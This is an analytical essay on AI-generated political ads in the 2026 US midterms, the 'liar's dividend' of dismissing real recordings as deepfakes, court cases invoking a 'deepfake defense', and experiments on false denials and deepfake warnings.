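Bond's verdict was about 2024, and by December 2025 she expected the next US campaign to look different. That month, in *2025 has seen an explosion of AI-generated slop*, Brumfiel and Bond (2025) discussed the AI videos that had filled social media that year. Bond described one that Trump had posted, in which he wears a crown and flies a fighter jet over protesters, dumping what looks like excrement on them. She didn't think anyone would take it for real. But Trump's whole administration had by then adopted this style, so she told listeners to expect "even more AI-generated political content" before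 the midterms.

Geoff Brumfiel, an NPR science correspondent, was more concerned about realistic fakes. He said OpenAI's video app Sora had made them very easy to produce and had reportedly generated scenes of people stuffing ballot boxes. The third video they discussed, of rabbits on a trampoline at night, fooled a lot of people on TikTok. This shows that many people could no longer rely on spotting visible flaws, but it is weak evidence about political fakes because few viewers have any reason to doubt a video of rabbits.

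Bond was right about the quantity. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had listed 33 political ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026 (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). Its September count was much higher (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), and by 11 October it had found 220 (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

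| Count in 2026 | Ads found | Spending on them | Share from Republican or conservative sponsors | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 27% |

After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a total from the fact-checking journalist Loreben Tuquero that was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024. The ratio is so large partly because the Wesleyan researchers had found less than $50,000 of such spending that year. The total also includes the cost of showing the advertisements, many of which were not deepfakes. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes uses ranging from replacing stock footage, such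 as a handshake, to imitating a candidate.

The share of advertisements with a disclaimer fell by almost half between May and October. Some of that fall may be due to the researchers searching partly for disclaimers, which made labelled advertisements the easiest to find and may have overrepresented them in the early counts. For the same reason, the true share in October was probably below 27 per cent. More labels might not have helped much. An expert told NPR that voters typically don't notice them (Jackson, 2026).

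James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, appeared in several fakes. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee showed an AI version of him reading out posts he really had written. In June a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity published six ads, one of which showed him in a dress, singing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". The six ads appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times, according to Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*. Ken Paxton, his Republican opponent, ran a fake in which Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender.

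Probably few people believed that Talarico sang in that dress. The false claim was in the lyrics, which presented him as a supporter of "changing the gender of all your offspring", although he had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another of the six used AI to illustrate an old trick, leaving out half of a quotation. It showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for men with guns, when he had called for a welcome mat and a lock on the door.

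These advertisements don't fit the sequence people feared in 2023 very well. Their sponsors were known, and some of the ads ran months before the vote, when the candidate had plenty of time to reply. But campaigns can buy an audience, so the ads reached voters, which most foreign operations in 2024 failed to do.

It could have done so in 2024 as well. Tuquero cites a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, which found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst there, thinks Trump's own use of AI images has since normalized it. If so, 2024 was quiet partly because campaigns held back, and the verdict on that year was not a reliable guide to the next. Voters had not become more tolerant, at least of deception. In a survey that Greenwood reports, 95 per cent of likely voters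 called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

Whether the advertisements won any votes is harder to establish. In September, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was still unclear whether they would turn out voters. NPR's review after the election was firmer, with the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won his race, and Republicans, whose side had paid for most of the AI advertisements, lost heavily.

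That is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, and the Republicans may have lost for reasons that no advertisement could have changed. To distinguish these possibilities, a campaign would have to show an AI advertisement in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with those in other areas. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an advertisement as AI may still be influenced by its false claims. Asking people whether they were fooled would therefore not show whether the advertisement influenced them.

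The targeting Bond mentioned in her verdict may also be yet to come. NPR reported in *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) that data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. Simon and Altay had concluded a year earlier that such targeting had shown only limited effects, though campaigns had not yet used it much.

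## Distrust and the liar's dividend

Most of the evidence about 2024 concerns whether fakes deceived voters. But people who know how convincing fakes can be may also stop trusting anything they see or hear, and someone caught on a genuine recording may escape blame by calling it a fake.

Deception and doubt are different problems, and they partly work against each other. A voter who doubts every recording won't be fooled by a deepfake and has little reason to believe a politician who calls a real video fake. The politician may still benefit, though, because the voter won't withdraw support over a video they ignore.

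Deepfakes don't seem to be more deceptive than other fake news. Christopher Lucas and two colleagues found that deepfake videos convinced over 40 per cent of a representative sample of Americans that made-up scandals had happened, but written headlines and audio were just as convincing, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of escaping blame by dismissing real evidence as fake, which is easier when convincing fakes exist. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2018) considered it different in kind from the other harms they listed, because the liar denies something that happened instead of inventing something that didn't. They also predicted that the dividend would grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, since someone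 who has never heard of them is unlikely to accept them as an excuse.

### The "deepfake defense" in court

Bond reported on the liar's dividend in NPR's *People are trying to claim real videos are deepfakes* in May 2023, and credited Chesney and Citron with the term. She described a lawsuit against Tesla by the family of a man who died when his Tesla crashed while using its self-driving feature. The family cited Elon Musk's remark at a 2016 conference that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person. A video of the remark had been on YouTube for nearly seven years. Tesla's lawyers answered that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes, and they described several.

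The judge, Evette Pennypacker, rejected that argument, roughly because it would work equally well against any recording of any famous person. She wrote that it would let Musk say whatever he liked in public and then avoid responsibility because the recording might be fake. She ordered him to testify under oath. Two men on trial for the January 6 riot at the US Capitol had also suggested that AI might have created or altered video showing them there, but courts convicted both. The lawyers for one of them had cited a deepfake of Barack Obama that researchers made in 2017.

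Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School, calls this tactic the "deepfake defense". She told Bond that lawyers were still free to try it and see what happened. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, expected courts to see more false accusations of fakery than fake evidence.

Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026) reports that three years later Pfefferkorn thought this had happened and that courts were still rejecting the argument. In a survey that January, 98 per cent of more than 900 federal judges said they had not yet faced a deepfake challenge in their courts. The survey did not cover state courts, including the California court that heard the Tesla case.

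Lawyers can benefit from questioning whether a video is real even if they lose the argument. Pfefferkorn told Bond that if juries came to expect technical proof that every video is real, lawyers could exploit that to run up the other side's costs. By 2026 she was also worried about cameras that cost about $9,000 and record where a picture came from. Jurors who know about them may be less inclined to believe a witness who has only an ordinary phone.

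A false denial is also easier to test in court than when a candidate posts it online. In court, a judge can make the speaker answer under oath, and a lawyer who makes frivolous arguments risks a professional penalty.

### Trump and the Harris crowd

In August 2024 Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd that met her plane. Bond told NPR readers that the crowd and the photograph were real and that Trump was exploiting people's growing distrust of what they see. She did not call his claim an example of the liar's dividend, and it isn't a perfect one.

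Trump was denying evidence that his opponent was popular. The photograph did not show him doing anything wrong, and Jackson and Conroy (2024) point out in *Apocalypse later?*, an article for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that he was not trying to escape accountability. Chesney and Citron had written about people dodging responsibility for their own words and actions, so the crowd claim fits only a broader version of their idea. That version may matter more in elections, because a politician can use it against any inconvenient fact, such as a long queue at a polling place.

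It was also a poor test of whether such claims work, because thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures. Some people online argued that the photograph must be fake because the side of the plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. Neither Bond nor Jackson and Conroy had figures on how many people believed Trump.

Jackson and Conroy give two examples closer to the original idea. Roger Stone, a political operative allied with Trump, insisted that a potentially incriminating recording of his voice was an AI forgery. In Argentina's 2023 election, candidates called authentic videos deepfakes and claimed that deepfakes were real.

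### Experiments with false denials

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such lies help the politicians who tell them. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments some watched the video instead.

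In four of the experiments, the politician then either did not reply or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. The researchers wrote two versions of this claim. One said that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

After a written report, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21, which are small to medium effects by the standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false denial. Even people from the opposing party softened, but on average only from strong to milder opposition.

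Video was much harder to deny. Only one of the four video tests found a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when politicians blamed their opponents in November 2022. The researchers had expected a weaker effect for video because people think it is harder to fake. Readers of a written story also have to choose between a politician's word and a reporter's, while people who watched the video had seen the politician say it. No more than a third of the people who saw no denial said they trusted the media.

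The wording of the denial may have made a difference too. After a written report, the politician only had to say the story was false, but after a video he or she had to claim it was a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one.

The one success with video may be an early sign of change. The share of participants who had not heard of software that makes fake videos fell from 22 per cent in February 2021 to 8 per cent in November 2022. If greater awareness explains the result, the effect has probably grown, since all five experiments ended before most people had used generative AI. But the November experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and drew its participants from a different survey company.

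It is less clear how much of the dividend depends on deepfakes. In another of the experiments, which had 2,996 participants and used only written reports, politicians who claimed misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised. They won only 0.06 more than those who simply denied the scandal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians denied scandals long before AI, and the experiment doesn't show that claiming misinformation works much better than a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also have become more believable now that people expect fakes, but they could not test this.

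Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and told them that the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale after the false claim, but at about 3 after the apology.

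That is a large difference, but it doesn't show that the lie won anyone over. The apology may have lowered the ratings by confirming that the politician was drunk, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent to compare against. The researchers estimated that about a sixth of the gap came from people thinking the video was fake.

The clips may have been unusually easy to doubt. Participants were unlikely to have seen them before, whereas many in the American experiments found the videos somewhat familiar. An edited clip that made Nancy Pelosi look drunk had also shown that slurred speech is easy to fake without AI. Even after reading an apology, people who saw the video of one of the two politicians were on average undecided about whether it had been manipulated.

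None of these experiments used audio on its own, although the fake Biden call, the Slovak recording and the recording that Stone disowned were all audio. A listener has less information to judge by than a viewer, so a false denial might work better against audio than against video.

The same evidence suggests a problem for honest politicians, since viewers who don't believe a false claim that a video is fake may not believe a true one either. Fact-checks may help counter the false claims. In one of the American experiments, a fact-check rejecting the politician's lie eliminated the gain from telling it, though that gain was small and statistically borderline.

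### Do warnings make people doubt real footage?

In Bond's August 2024 article, Hany Farid asked whether people who constantly see convincing fakes "start to just doubt everything". He thought even harmless uses of AI, such as memes, could add to the doubt. In Bond's December article, carried by Michigan Public, Farid said people had "just started to give up". Giving up is different from doubt, because a person who doubts a video might still look for a second source. Farid offered no survey or experiment to support either remark.

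Experiments on warnings come closest to testing Farid's idea. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed 1,396 people an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording and half a deepfake of it. Some also saw a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning made people more likely to call the video fake whether it was fake or real, and did not help them tell the difference.

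A second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning again made people more suspicious, and it affected which policies they associated with Romney. This supports part of Chesney and Citron's prediction, that teaching people about deepfakes makes them doubt real evidence. However, the warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers could easily have taken it as a comment on that video. A news story read a month earlier would probably have a weaker effect.

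*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or a lesser wrong. A general warning made viewers less likely to think the person was guilty, but no more likely to call the video a deepfake. A specific warning that this video was fake did not remove its influence, even among people who said they believed the warning. Someone can therefore be too suspicious of real footage and still be influenced by a video they know is fake.

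None of these studies combined a warning with a politician's false denial. That would be the most direct test of whether public education increases the liar's dividend.

Outside experiments, doubt about recordings seems to depend more on political loyalty than on a general loss of trust. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a fake recording that circulated in Sudan during its civil war. Many people rejected it, but only 10.3 per cent of the comments mentioned the use of AI, while 37 per cent expressed distrust of the source. Commenters mostly judged the recording by whether it suited their politics. People who comment on political posts are probably more partisan than most, so others may be more open to doubt about the technology itself.

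If warnings do make people distrust real videos, some coverage of deepfakes may be doing harm. Jackson and Conroy worry that predictions of disaster could be self-fulfilling, because frightened people who feel unable to tell what is real may stop trying. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff and her colleagues concede that raising awareness can increase distrust. The criticism also applies to some of Bond's early work, such as her advice in 2023 to prepare for lots of deepfakes, although her reports on false denials also warned against dismissing real material as fake.

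In a December 2025 broadcast with Bond, Geoff Brumfiel said researchers had a similar concern. They did not want people to become cynical and assume that everything is fake, because wrongdoers could then dismiss real evidence against them. Brumfiel and Bond also told listeners that they would probably be fooled sooner or later, but Brumfiel suggested steps they could take, such as searching for news reports of the event in a video. This is better advice than a warning alone because a search can confirm that a real video is real.

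### Public trust in 2026

In Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,591 American adults for NPR and PBS News, 85 per cent thought AI-made political content was likely to spread misleading information about the elections. Sixty-six per cent were confident that their state or local government would run a fair and accurate vote, down from 76 per cent in October 2024.

The details of the poll don't support a link between those two findings. More than eight in ten people in every political group expected AI to mislead, yet confidence fell by 16 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, and rose by three among Republicans. A change in who held power seems a likelier explanation than AI. The share who named misleading information as the biggest threat to elections had also fallen, from 35 per cent in January 2020 to 26 per cent.

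AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 37 per cent of adults had difficulty knowing whether information they came across about the midterms was true. Trust in what the federal government says about elections and politics had dropped from 22 to 13 per cent since 2024. But trust in its information about jobs, health care and the environment had fallen by about as much, so the cause is probably broader than election deepfakes.

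The government has also given people reasons to doubt it. In January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The White House then posted an altered version that showed her in tears. When critics objected, a White House official replied that the "memes will continue" (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*). David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, thought calling the picture a meme was an attempt to pass it off as a joke and avoid criticism.

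The White House's excuse differed from the one Chesney and Citron described, because the picture really was fake. But the altered picture could make their kind of excuse more believable, because people who know about it have good reason to question the next photograph from the same account. Anyone could compare the altered picture with the original, which Noem's account had already posted. Without the original, Levy Armstrong might have had to convince people that she had not been crying.
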